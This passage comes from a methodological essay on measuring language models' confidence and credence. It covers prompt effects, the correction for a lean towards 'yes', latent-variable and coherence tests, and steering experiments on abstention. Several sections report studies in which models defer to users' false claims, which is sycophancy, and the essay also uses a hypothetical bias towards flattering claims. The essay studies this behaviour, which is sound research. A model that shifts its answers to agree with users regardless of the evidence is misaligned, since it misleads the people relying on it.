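| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
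| Bare question | .149 | .568 |
| Question alone | .229 | .611 |
| Request for a short guess | .582 | .719 |
| Request for a guess in a set format | .663 | .759 |
| Request for a guess in a set format, with its probability | .732 | .757 |

AUROC rose in all 20 combinations between the first and last rows of the table. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so neither a constant offset nor a uniform stretch could have changed it. The two prompts are therefore not even congeneric, the loosest of the four degrees of equivalence. The last step in the table, adding the request for a probability, raised mean confidence by .069 but hardly changed AUROC, as we would expect from a shift that preserves the order. Some answers could still have changed places without affecting AUROC.

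The models had originally produced these answers under the full prompt in the last row, so Kim and Kang also checked how much that mattered. They used a second set of answers, which the models had given when asked only for a short guess. Mean confidence in these answers rose from .157 with the bare question to .545 with the full prompt, and AUROC rose from .573 to .730. About 40% of them were identical to the original answers, but the results suggest that the choice of answers explains only part of the effect.

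Token confidence also reflects wording. After a bare question, a model may be about to write "The film was directed by David Fincher", which makes "David" an unlikely first word even if the model is sure of the director. An instruction to give a short guess rules out the longer sentence and so raises the probability of "David". Kim and Kang's results show how much the form of an answer can matter. Under the full prompt, the models' right answers had a mean token confidence of .833, while the datasets' reference answers to the same questions had only .460. Stated confidence also depends on form. On trivia questions, models stated .114 more confidence in the reference form of a correct answer than in another accepted form.

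When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, changing the prompt moved AUROC by only .043 on average. This fits the idea that much of the original effect came from the many ways to word a free answer. The direction of the effect also depends on training. AUROC rose in every test of four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but in only 9 of 20 combinations with base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

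The higher AUROC makes the full prompt more useful for spotting wrong answers, but it does not mean that .732 is a better estimate of the models' credence. Mean confidence was above accuracy in all 20 combinations under the full prompt, and below it in 18 of them after the bare question.

### Answers presented as the model's own

A language model can assign higher confidence to an answer in its own turn of a chat than to the same answer in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They placed each of the four options in either the model's turn or the user's and asked the model for its confidence in that option. The researchers had therefore supplied most of the answers in the model's turn.

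| Method | Average rise when the answer is in the model's turn | Smallest and largest rise among the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | .158 | .070 to .312 |
| Stated percentage | .181 | .015 to .354 |
| Verbal label, converted to a number | .268 | .025 to .461 |

A researcher could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the rise in confidence depended heavily on the model and the method. For GPT-5.2, the three methods gave rises of .076, .112 and .222. The rise also varied between answers, and some wrong answers had a confidence close to zero when they appeared in the user's turn but up to .60 when they appeared in the model's. The position of the answer may not explain the whole shift, because the prompts also differed in small ways, such as asking about "your answer" rather than "the answer".

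When each of the four options appeared in the model's turn, the average confidences in them added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, although only one option can be right. When the options appeared in the user's turn, the totals were between 135% and 243%. These totals need not be inconsistent, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues treat them that way, because each option was presented in a separate conversation as the answer already given. If a model gets 75% of such questions right, the fact that it gave an answer is good evidence for that answer, whichever option it is. It could then have 75% confidence in each option, for a total of 300%, without any contradiction between the four conversations. The evidence was misleading because the researchers had planted the answers, but the model had no way to detect this.

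Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing a model its answer as if the user had written it, because this improved calibration. But better calibration does not necessarily bring the measured confidence closer to the model's credence.

### Added sentences with no consistent direction

Some prompt changes seem to shift answers in no particular direction. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to write sentences that share a question's topic but don't help answer it. One such sentence, added before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, was "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They gave 26 models a set of high-school statistics questions and collected 30 answers to each question with added sentences and 30 without. The change in the number of right answers was centred near zero for all 26 models.

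This result supports averaging over neutral contexts, but it comes from one benchmark and concerns accuracy rather than confidence. An added sentence could raise a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike without changing which answers it gives. An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions on individual questions. The added sentences did change some answers, and across six benchmarks Wu and colleagues found that the answers that shifted least were the most likely to be right. The size of the effect therefore depended on the question, even where its direction did not favour right or wrong answers overall.

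This result is consistent with the two earlier experiments because they varied different features of the prompt. Kim and Kang changed the instructions, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the apparent author of the answer. Adding a remark about a castle changes neither. Whether prompt errors average out therefore depends on which features vary within the prompt population.

### Correcting for a lean towards "yes"

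A researcher can remove one kind of directional bias by also asking the reversed question. Let $c$ be the credence in A in log-odds. If the model's credences in A and not-A sum to 1, its credence in not-A is $-c$. Now suppose the model leans towards "yes", which adds $b$ to the log-odds of whatever statement the prompt asks about. The two readings are

$$\ell_A = c + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{not-}A} = -c + b$$

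Adding the equations eliminates $c$, and subtracting them eliminates $b$:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_A + \ell_{\text{not-}A}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_A - \ell_{\text{not-}A})$$

Suppose the model gives .80 for A and .40 for not-A. In log-odds these are 1.39 and −0.41. The lean is half their sum, 0.49, and the credence is half their difference, 0.90, or .71 as a probability.

The lean can also be negative. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to answer "no" whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. Readings of .60 for A and .20 for not-A would give a lean of −0.49 and the same credence of .71.

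The derivation assumes that the model's credences are coherent. If a model really had a credence of .80 in A and .40 in not-A, the figure of .71 would describe neither. The derivation also assumes that the lean is equally strong in both wordings. If the lean is $b_1$ for A and $b_2$ for not-A, the calculation gives $c + (b_1 - b_2)/2$. For example, leans of 0.79 and 0.19 would produce the same readings of .80 and .40 from a credence of .64.

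The leans may not be equal. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party." Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic, some "yes" and some "no". They calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where the right answer was "yes" and where it was "no", and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on this measure.

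Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning that expressed negation with a prefix ("incorrect") or with "not" ("not correct"). A question such as "Is it not probable that …?" can also sound like an invitation to agree. These results measure accuracy, so they do not give the size of $b$, but they are a reason to measure it with several forms of negation. If "Is it false that A?" and "Is it true that not-A?" lead to different corrected credences, at least one of the corrections is wrong.

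Reversed questions would help to interpret the leading prompts in the running example, which average 1.4. Suppose the credence is 0.4 and the phrase "It is well known that …, isn't it?" adds 1.0 to the reading for any statement. The reading for not-A should then be −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6, and the correction recovers the credence as (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4. If the credence is 1.4 and the leading prompts measure it correctly, the reading for not-A should be −1.4.

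The correction would miss both hedging and exaggeration. If the credence is 1.4 and the neutral prompts pull every reading towards .50, the readings could be 0.4 for A and −0.4 for not-A. These sum to zero, so the researcher would find no lean and accept a credence of 0.4. If the leading prompts instead stretched a credence of 0.4 to 1.4, the reading for not-A would be −1.4 and the lean would again appear to be zero.

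### Whether a leading prompt is evidence

A leading prompt might change the credence itself, rather than only adding error to the reading as we have assumed so far. If someone who is often right says that A is well known, a sensible listener becomes more confident in A. The readings of .60 under the neutral prompt and .80 under the leading prompt could then both be accurate, one before the model receives this evidence and the other after. Averaging them would give a credence that the model has in neither conversation.

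Bayes' theorem makes the objection hard to dismiss, because in log-odds evidence also works by addition:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \ln\frac{P(\text{user asserts A} \mid \text{A is true})}{P(\text{user asserts A} \mid \text{A is false})}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 1.4 in log-odds is rational if users are $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely to assert A when it is true as when it is false. A lean of 1.0 produces the same reading. If an assertion of not-A is equally strong evidence, the reversed-question correction still returns 0.4, but this is now the credence before the user spoke, so the correction does not separate evidence from error.

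*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides some of the best support for the objection. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave four leading models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, MMLU-Pro questions that the models had already answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it was just the user's belief. They also followed it more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate in the past. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's option.

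Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models were trying to please the user by varying who would see the answer. They told the model either that the user would see it or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. Lukassen and colleagues found another response that looks like weighing evidence. A claim that 90% of people preferred an answer moved every typed model more than a claim that 60% did.

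Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was better informed, so the models seem to have given the user's word too much weight. The experiments measured which answers the models chose, so we cannot use the results to calculate how far a leading phrase should move a confidence reading.

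When a model gives evidence too much weight, its belief is faulty, but a measurement of that belief can still be accurate. Suppose an assertion justifies a rise of 0.4 in the model's credence, but the credence rises by 1.0. The model has overreacted, but a reading of 1.4 still accurately reflects what it now believes.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure the extra weight a model gives the user's opinion, in probabilities, using *BASIL*, a framework for separating rational updating from excessive agreement with the user. They ask a model how likely an outcome is with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. If the three readings were .60, .68 and .80, the first rise of .08 would be the effect of hearing any opinion, and the further .12 would be the effect of hearing it from the user. Across three kinds of task, they found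 robust evidence of shifts towards the user's view. The comparison assumes that the user's opinion is no stronger evidence than the third party's. It also counts any error that both opinions cause in the first .08, where it looks like rational updating.

Atwell and colleagues also ask the model for the ingredients of Bayes' theorem and check whether its final probability follows from them. In their experiments the evidence is a fact such as the country where an action takes place, but a researcher could use the user's assertion instead. If the model puts A at .60 and thinks a user would assert it with probability .50 if it is true and .30 if it is false, its probability after the assertion should be

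$$\frac{.50 \times .60}{.50 \times .60 + .30 \times .40} = .71$$

A reading of .80 would then be .09 too high by the model's own figures. But those figures are also readings, and a bias towards high numbers could affect all of them. Atwell and colleagues say they do not take the stated probabilities to correspond to internal states. Their test can show that a model's readings are inconsistent, but not whether a credence changed or only a reading.

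### Separating a changed state from an error

Psychologists face the same problem with moods. Someone who is unusually anxious before an exam gives a high score on an anxiety questionnaire, and the score may be a correct measurement of how they feel that day. Latent state-trait theory extends classical test theory to such cases by dividing the true score in two:

$$\text{reading} = \underbrace{\text{trait} + \text{state residual}}_{\text{state}} + \text{error}$$

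*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* explains that the state is a person's expected score in a particular situation, and the trait is that person's expected score across situations. For a language model, a proposition again replaces the person, and the text before the question replaces the situation. If neutral and leading wording are two equally common situations in the running example, the states are 0.4 and 1.4, the trait is 0.9, and the state residuals are −0.5 and +0.5. The remaining differences of up to 0.2 between prompts of the same kind count as error.

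Latent state-trait theory splits reliability into two parts, as Nacke and Mayer (2025) describe in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*. Consistency is the share of the variance in readings that comes from traits, and occasion-specificity is the share that comes from state residuals. If, across many propositions, the traits have a variance of 2.0, the state residuals 1.5 and the errors 1.5, then consistency is 2.0/5.0 = .40, occasion-specificity is 1.5/5.0 = .30, and reliability is their sum, .70. A measure of someone's general anxiety should have high consistency, and a measure of their present anxiety should have high occasion-specificity. Similarly, a researcher who wants to measure the credence a model has across conversations needs high consistency. The reliability of .70 alone would not show that more than two-fifths of the reliable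 variance depends on the context.

To separate the state from the error, a researcher has to ask several questions in the same situation. After the user has asserted A, the researcher could ask for a percentage, a verbal label and a true-or-false answer. If only the percentage rises, then under the theory most of the rise counts as error or as an effect of that question. If all three answers shift in the same direction, the shift counts as a change of state. The researcher also has to make equivalence assumptions, for example that the answer to each question depends on the state in the same way on every occasion.

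Like a true score, though, a state is still an expected reading. A bias that affects all three questions is therefore part of the state by definition, even if the credence has not moved. Researchers can remove some of these biases by using questions that a bias and a real change affect differently. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, do this with a questionnaire on negative emotions that includes both "Worries a lot" and "Is relaxed, handles stress well". Someone who becomes more worried should agree more with the first item and less with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will endorse both. Their model has a separate term for such differences between positively and negatively worded items, so they do not count as changes of mood.

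Reversed questions serve the same purpose for a language model. In the table, the user asserts A at the start of the conversation, and the researcher then asks a neutrally worded question about either A or not-A.

| Effect of the user's assertion | Reading for A | Reading for not-A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| The credence in A rises by 1.0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| The model leans towards "yes" by 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
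| The model reports the user's view without adopting it | 1.4 | −1.4 |

Reversing the question helps distinguish a change in the model's credence from a lean towards "yes", but not from deference to the user. The result with the independent grader is evidence against deference that depends on the user seeing the answer. However, training could also have given the model a habit of repeating users' views no matter who sees the answer, and the test with the grader doesn't rule that out.

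Tinhof and Mayer also distinguish random situations, whose features nobody recorded, from fixed ones the researcher chose in advance. In their example, 425 people described themselves online and offline. With fixed situations, a researcher can separate the average effect of being online from how that effect differs between people. Neutral and leading contexts are also fixed situations, so the same method separates a constant shift from one that varies between propositions. Tinhof and Mayer recommend samples of 300 to 500 people, with at least two occasions, two methods and two questions per method. A language model can answer several hundred propositions under such a design much more easily than people can.

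### When a prompt feature cannot be evidence

By Bayes' theorem, a feature of the prompt is evidence about A only if it is more or less likely to appear when A is true than when A is false. Whether a prompt requests a percentage or a label normally has nothing to do with who directed *Fight Club*. The instruction to keep a guess short is also unrelated to the answers, so the rise in Kim and Kang's experiment cannot be a rational response to new information about them.

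Assertions are harder to classify because the researcher has information that the model lacks. A researcher who puts "It is well known that" before every proposition, true or false, knows that the phrase is uninformative, but nothing in the single prompt the model receives indicates this. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the support available when the model answers, and by that standard some rise in confidence may be reasonable. The researcher could remove the difference by telling the model that a coin toss decided whether the prompt would assert A or not-A. The assertion would then be equally likely whether A is true or false, so a model that accepted this should ignore the assertion. Any remaining shift would be unwarranted, though it could still be a shift in the credence.

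Another test uses the fact that rational people cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their credence on average. Suppose a model has a credence of .60 in A, and users assert whichever of A and not-A is true 70% of the time. The chance that a user asserts A is .60 × .70 + .40 × .30 = .54. The credence should rise to .78 if the user asserts A and fall to .39 if the user asserts not-A. Weighted by the probability of each assertion, the average is .54 × .78 + .46 × .39 = .60, the model's original credence. If the model became more confident in A whichever assertion it saw, at least one of the changes could not be rational.

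He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this principle into a regression that does not need the right answers. They compare a model's belief at the start of its reasoning, $b_{\text{prior}}$, with its belief at the end, using another model to score both from the text. Over many questions, they fit

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change in belief. The slope $\beta_1$, which they call the Martingale Score, should be zero if the starting belief does not predict the change. In forecasts, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, He and colleagues found that models commonly moved further in the direction they already favoured. Random error in the first measurement would push the slope below zero, so it does not explain this result.

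The same regression could test whether the effect of a leading prompt depends on the reading under a neutral prompt, provided the researcher also reports the intercept $\beta_0$. A phrase that raised every probability by .10 would produce a slope of zero and an intercept of .10, so the Martingale Score alone would not reveal the shift.

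## Testing whether one credence lies behind the readings

The corrections for directional bias assume that the model has a credence that the prompt distorts. A realist about credence treats this as a hypothesis to test. On this view, the model already has a degree of belief in the claim, and that belief is a common cause of every reading, so the readings go up because the credence does. If we instead define credence as the average of the readings, a rise in the readings raises the credence by definition.

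Borsboom illustrates the difference with socio-economic status, which sociologists work out from a person's income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise therefore raises someone's status rather than resulting from it. Psychologists, by contrast, usually think of intelligence as something that exists before the test and helps produce the answers. *Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes* (2013) similarly contrasts theories that treat test answers as effects of a common cause with theories that treat them as a sample from a domain of behaviour. A true score over a prompt population is an average over such a domain.

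### The latent variable model

An unobserved cause of this kind is a latent variable. If $c_i$ is the model's credence in proposition $i$, in log-odds, the reading from prompt $j$ is

$$X_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,c_i + e_{ij}$$

This looks like the equation for congeneric prompts, but with $c_i$ in place of the true score on a reference prompt. Every prompt has a true score by definition, but the model may not have a credence. *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* (van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla, 2017) traces the idea to Spearman's 1904 work. Spearman noticed that people's scores on many different mental tests were all positively correlated, and proposed general intelligence as the single cause.

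The measurement model's main assumption is local independence, meaning that the readings are unrelated once we hold the latent variable fixed. In the earlier example of a leading phrase, the readings from two neutral prompts correlated at .67 across propositions because both depended on the credence. Among propositions to which the language model gives exactly the same credence, the correlation should be zero.

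A researcher cannot pick out propositions with equal credence, but local independence also restricts the covariances over all the propositions. If $\sigma^2_c$ is the variance of the credences, the covariance between prompts $j$ and $k$ is $b_j b_k \sigma^2_c$. There are three ways to divide four prompts into two pairs. For each division, we multiply the covariance of one pair by the covariance of the other, and the result should always be $b_1 b_2 b_3 b_4 \sigma^4_c$. (Three prompts are too few for this check, because the three stretches can usually be set to match the three covariances exactly.)

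The table applies the check to the leading phrase from the earlier example. The phrase's effect had a variance of .67 across propositions. The credence gives any two prompts a covariance of 2.0, and the phrase adds .67 when both prompts are leading.

| Division of the four prompts | Prompts 1 and 2 neutral, 3 and 4 leading | All four leading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 2.00 × 2.67 = 5.33 | 2.67 × 2.67 = 7.11 |
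| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 2.00 × 2.00 = 4.00 | 2.67 × 2.67 = 7.11 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 2.00 × 2.00 = 4.00 | 2.67 × 2.67 = 7.11 |

With two prompts of each kind, the products differ, so a single credence with independent errors cannot explain the readings. This result refutes the model, whereas no data could refute the true-score equation, as Borsboom complained. The model is also a poor fit for the confidence formats that Ghosh and colleagues compared. Among three formats, exactly one correlation was negative, and one common cause cannot produce that pattern.

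Even if the data pass, the measurement model may be wrong. Van Bork and colleagues point out that other causal structures can always produce the same correlations. Borsboom cites a 1978 experiment in which people tossed coins and the researcher scored the results as answers to test items. The scores fitted a standard latent variable model perfectly, although no ability lay behind them. Borsboom also notes that a model with one continuous latent variable implies the same covariances as a model with two distinct classes. So if a graded credence fits the covariances between prompts, the hypothesis that the language model merely sorts claims into "accept" and "reject" will fit them too.

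Because of this ambiguity, some psychologists use the equation but treat the latent variable as a convenient summary of what the readings share. Van Bork and colleagues reply that a researcher who wants to measure something needs the causal interpretation, because it gives a reason to expect local independence and to care about the variance the readings share rather than the variance unique to each.

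### The causes of error

If the credence is a cause, the errors should have causes too. *A causal theory of error scores* (Van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2023) defines the error on a test item as the combined effect of the many causes specific to that item. It divides these causes into characteristics, which differ between people (such as familiarity with a word in the question), and circumstances, which differ between occasions (such as a distracting noise).

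A language model's readings can be affected by characteristics, which differ between propositions, and by circumstances, which change from one call to the next. Whether a claim is about spelling is a characteristic, and it might matter whenever a prompt contains the word "correct". The random draw of tokens is a circumstance. Local independence allows both kinds of cause, as long as the causes that affect one prompt's readings are unrelated to those that affect another's.

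### A bias that looks like a credence

When all four prompts in the table are leading, the products agree and the latent variable model fits. But the latent variable is then the credence plus the language model's susceptibility to the leading phrase, and this susceptibility accounts for a quarter of the variance (.67 of 2.67). The four prompts share the susceptibility just as they share the credence, so their covariances cannot separate the two.

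In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, which can expose some shared biases. The researcher measures at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and compares the correlations. A depression questionnaire should correlate strongly with an interview that measures depression, and less strongly with an anxiety questionnaire. If the two questionnaires correlate just as strongly, the answers may depend mostly on how people fill in questionnaires.

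To apply the design to credence, a researcher could ask a language model to rate each claim's likelihood and importance, once as a percentage and once as a verbal label. In this invented example, likelihood and importance are unrelated, and each has a variance of 2.0. Each method adds its own effect with a variance of 1.0, such as higher percentages for claims that contain figures, and error adds another 1.0. The other two columns also include a bias towards flattering claims, with a variance of 1.0.

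| Pair of readings | No shared bias | Flattery raises every rating | Flattery raises only likelihood ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood as a percentage, likelihood as a label | .50 | .60 | .60 |
| Likelihood as a percentage, importance as a percentage | .25 | .40 | .22 |
| Likelihood as a percentage, importance as a label | 0 | .20 | 0 |

A bias that affects every rating shows up in the last row, where the readings share neither an attribute nor a method and should be unrelated. If the bias affects only ratings of likelihood, the last row stays at zero and the first row rises from .50 to .60, so the researcher would overestimate how well the two methods measure credence. The design therefore works only if the second attribute is open to the same bias as the credence. The methods must also differ in more than wording, so two phrasings of a request for a percentage would count as one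 method.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using the design to evaluate language models, with different ways of prompting as the methods. In its hypothetical example, a model interprets Bengali idioms accurately when the questions are in English but badly when they are in Bengali. The high score in English would then be due to the method rather than to a general understanding of idioms.

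Two studies suggest that this concern is realistic for confidence. Xia and colleagues found that most of the ten confidence methods they tested were robust to rewording but responded very little to differences that ought to matter. Such unresponsive readings will agree across prompts whatever the model believes. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapts scales that clinical questionnaires use to detect people who deny or exaggerate their symptoms whatever the question. The adapted scales identify language models whose yes-or-no confidence reports follow a fixed habit. Reports from models that passed this screen carried information about individual questions that the other models' reports lacked. The paper calls this a test for informative confidence, which need not involve introspection.

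### The law of total probability as a test

If all of a model's readings came from one coherent set of credences, they would also have to obey the rules of probability. Noise can make them break these rules, as already seen with the simple identities for "A and B" and "A or B". In October 2026, Potash tested seven models on a harder rule, the law of total probability, and separated inconsistency that persists across wordings from inconsistency that does not.

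In one of the problems, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from past reports. Given all the information, the probability that a newspaper called the *Vigoum Gazette* is careful is .258. The probability that the plant will close is .114 if the *Gazette* is careful and .374 if it is careless. The overall probability must be the weighted average:

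$$.258 \times .114 + .742 \times .374 = .307$$

Potash asked each model for all of these probabilities in separate conversations, so no answer could influence another. The residual $r$ is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the weighted average of its other answers. If that average is .307 and the model's direct answer for the closure is .35, the residual is −0.62 + 0.81 = 0.19. The residual depends only on the model's own answers, so a model can have a residual of zero and still be wrong about the plant.

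The main results cover 90 problems in which a model had to infer a hidden fact. Some were about the reliability of sources, some were about faults in machinery, and others were chains of linked claims. The chains used invented names so that models could not answer from memory. Many problems stated every probability, and the rest used words such as "usually".

### Separating persistent inconsistency from noise

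A model with coherent credences would still have non-zero residuals if its answers varied with the wording. Potash therefore put some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For problem $i$ and wording $k$, the residual is

$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the part that persists across wordings and $e_{ik}$ is rewording noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This is the true-score equation again, with a useful addition. For coherent credences, read without bias, $\mu_i$ should be close to zero, so the researcher has a target that does not come from the readings.

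Suppose one problem has residuals of .5, .3 and .7, and another has −.4, .1 and .3. The means are .5 and 0. To estimate the noise, we take the squared distances from each mean, add them up and divide by two (one less than the number of wordings):

$$\frac{0 + .04 + .04}{2} = .04, \qquad \frac{.16 + .01 + .09}{2} = .13$$

The estimated noise variance is the average of these, .085.

The average of the squared means is (.25 + 0)/2 = .125. This overstates the persistent part, because a mean of three noisy residuals is itself noisy. If the noise is independent between wordings, averaging three of them divides its variance by three, so the squared mean is too large by $\sigma^2/3$ on average. Subtracting this amount gives

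$$.125 - \frac{.085}{3} \approx .097, \qquad \sqrt{.097} \approx .31$$

The persistent part is about .31 in log-odds, compared with .35 without the correction. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Potash sets the persistent part to zero.

The persistent part includes a lean that all the problems share and a spread between problems. In the example, the lean is .25, the average of the two means. Its square accounts for .0625 of the persistent part, and the remaining .034 is the square of the spread, so the spread is about .18. Subtracting .25 from every residual would remove the lean but not the spread.

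Here are the results for the seven models. The mean residual is the average of the absolute values, using one wording of each of the 90 problems. The other columns come from 83 residuals that Potash measured in all three wordings.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Lean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .08 | .08 (.02 to .13) | .16 | −.01 | .08 |
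| Claude Opus 5.5 | .12 | .00 (.00 to .14) | .34 | +.01 | .00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | .15 | .27 (.10 to .40) | .30 | +.08 | .26 |
| Grok 4.7 | .21 | .21 (.00 to .32) | .51 | +.05 | .20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .26 | .28 (.10 to .40) | .50 | −.11 | .26 |
| GLM 5.3 | .26 | .11 (.00 to .25) | .53 | −.07 | .09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | .37 | .35 (.15 to .48) | .64 | +.14 | .32 |

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent part is more than twice as large. If further wordings behave like the first three, averaging over nine wordings instead of using one would reduce the typical residual (root mean square) from .54 to .21 for GLM and from .57 to .33 for Gemini. Averaging over an unlimited number would reduce it to .11 for GLM and .28 for Gemini. But the two intervals overlap, so GLM's advantage is uncertain.

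For most of the models, the spread accounts for nearly all of the persistent part. The lean contributes at most a sixth of the persistent part's square, except in GLM, where it contributes about 40% of a small total. A fixed correction would therefore help little. DeepSeek was almost perfectly consistent on most problems, but a few consistently caused it to err.

Inconsistency depended heavily on the kind of problem. When a problem about sources or machinery stated every number, no model's mean residual exceeded .055. On chains of claims described only in words, it reached .64 for Gemini and .80 for Haiku. More reasoning did not seem to help. The two most consistent models wrote about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with 16,900 for DeepSeek. A model's answers were also no more consistent on wordings that led it to reason for longer.

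Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of .40 to .62. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of one probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. Where the disagreement was large, the direct answers had the larger errors for Gemini, while the weighted averages did for Haiku and DeepSeek.

One of DeepSeek's inconsistencies came from a separate set of problems about cause and effect. DeepSeek was asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. It answered .6735, although its other answers correctly implied .605. The first figure is exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, so DeepSeek apparently answered a different question. The gap is therefore not evidence of two conflicting credences in one proposition.

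### Coherent but displaced

For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct answers differed from the weighted averages by no more than 2 percentage points on average. We would expect this if one coherent set of credences lay behind the answers, but also if the model calculated each answer from the numbers in the problem. The problems described only in words therefore provide better evidence. On those, the persistent part was .11 for GPT and .00 for Opus (interval .00 to .17).

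The prompt can also affect readings that are coherent. Suppose a researcher adds "The *Gazette* is famously careful" to the textile problem, and the model raises its probability that the *Gazette* is careful from .258 to .50. The probability of closure should then be .50 × .114 + .50 × .374 = .244. If the model answers .244, the residual is zero, as it was at .307. The added sentence has moved the readings from one coherent set to another, and the test cannot show which set, if either, matches what the model believed beforehand.

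A cruder bias would fail the test. If a bias towards "yes" adds 1.0 to the log-odds of every answer, the model's direct answer rises from .307 to .55. Its probabilities for "careful" and "careless" rise to .49 and .89, which add up to more than 1, and its weighted average rises to .67. The residual is about −0.54. Checking answers against the law of total probability can therefore detect a bias that shifts every answer equally, but not one that leaves the model's probabilities consistent with each other. Potash's three wordings were all neutral, so the study measures neither kind of bias.

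Failing the test refutes only the combined hypothesis that a model has credences, that they are coherent, and that the readings reflect them accurately, so the model may still have credences. People's beliefs are often incoherent, and a persistent residual of .28 could mean that Gemini has credences that conflict with one another.

### Changing the confidence itself

Correlations and coherence tests rely only on observing the readings. An experimenter would have better evidence that the credence causes the readings if they could change it and see the readings change too. Psychologists rarely have this option. Van Bork and colleagues discuss the idea of lowering someone's intelligence by giving them a lot of alcohol. If their test score fell, we could not tell whether the alcohol had affected their intelligence or directly affected their answers.

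Borsboom adds that the usual latent variable model concerns differences between people. It may explain why Einstein would score higher than John, but it does not follow that Einstein's own score would fall if his intelligence did. Height is different, because we can put Einstein in platform shoes and see that he reaches the same shelf as a taller person. For a language model, the corresponding step is to change its confidence about a question without changing the question.

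Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) attempted this at Google DeepMind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all older than the models in Potash's study.

In the first, the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded two readings. One was the token confidence in the chosen option, which they adjusted to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. The other was a verbal label, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", that the model gave after seeing its own answer.

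The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose on 56.6% of the questions. An increase of .10 in its token confidence from the first phase predicted a drop of about 12 percentage points in its chance of abstaining. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as that of question difficulty or of how easily a search could find relevant text.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma alone. They took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a large margin between its best answer and abstaining, and 25 with a small margin. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a "steering vector", a pattern of activity that they could add to or subtract from the model's own while it worked on other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions without steering, 66.5%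 with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, even though it answered nearly all of them under the push towards high confidence.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The threshold and the confidence from the first phase had effects of similar size on how often GPT-4o abstained. The model was very cautious. At a confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. The original wording of the instruction had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

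### What the intervention adds

The steering experiment shows that something inside Gemma affects whether it answers and is related to its token confidence. Correlations between readings could not have shown this. It is less clear whether this something is a credence. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vector from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may represent a general willingness to answer.

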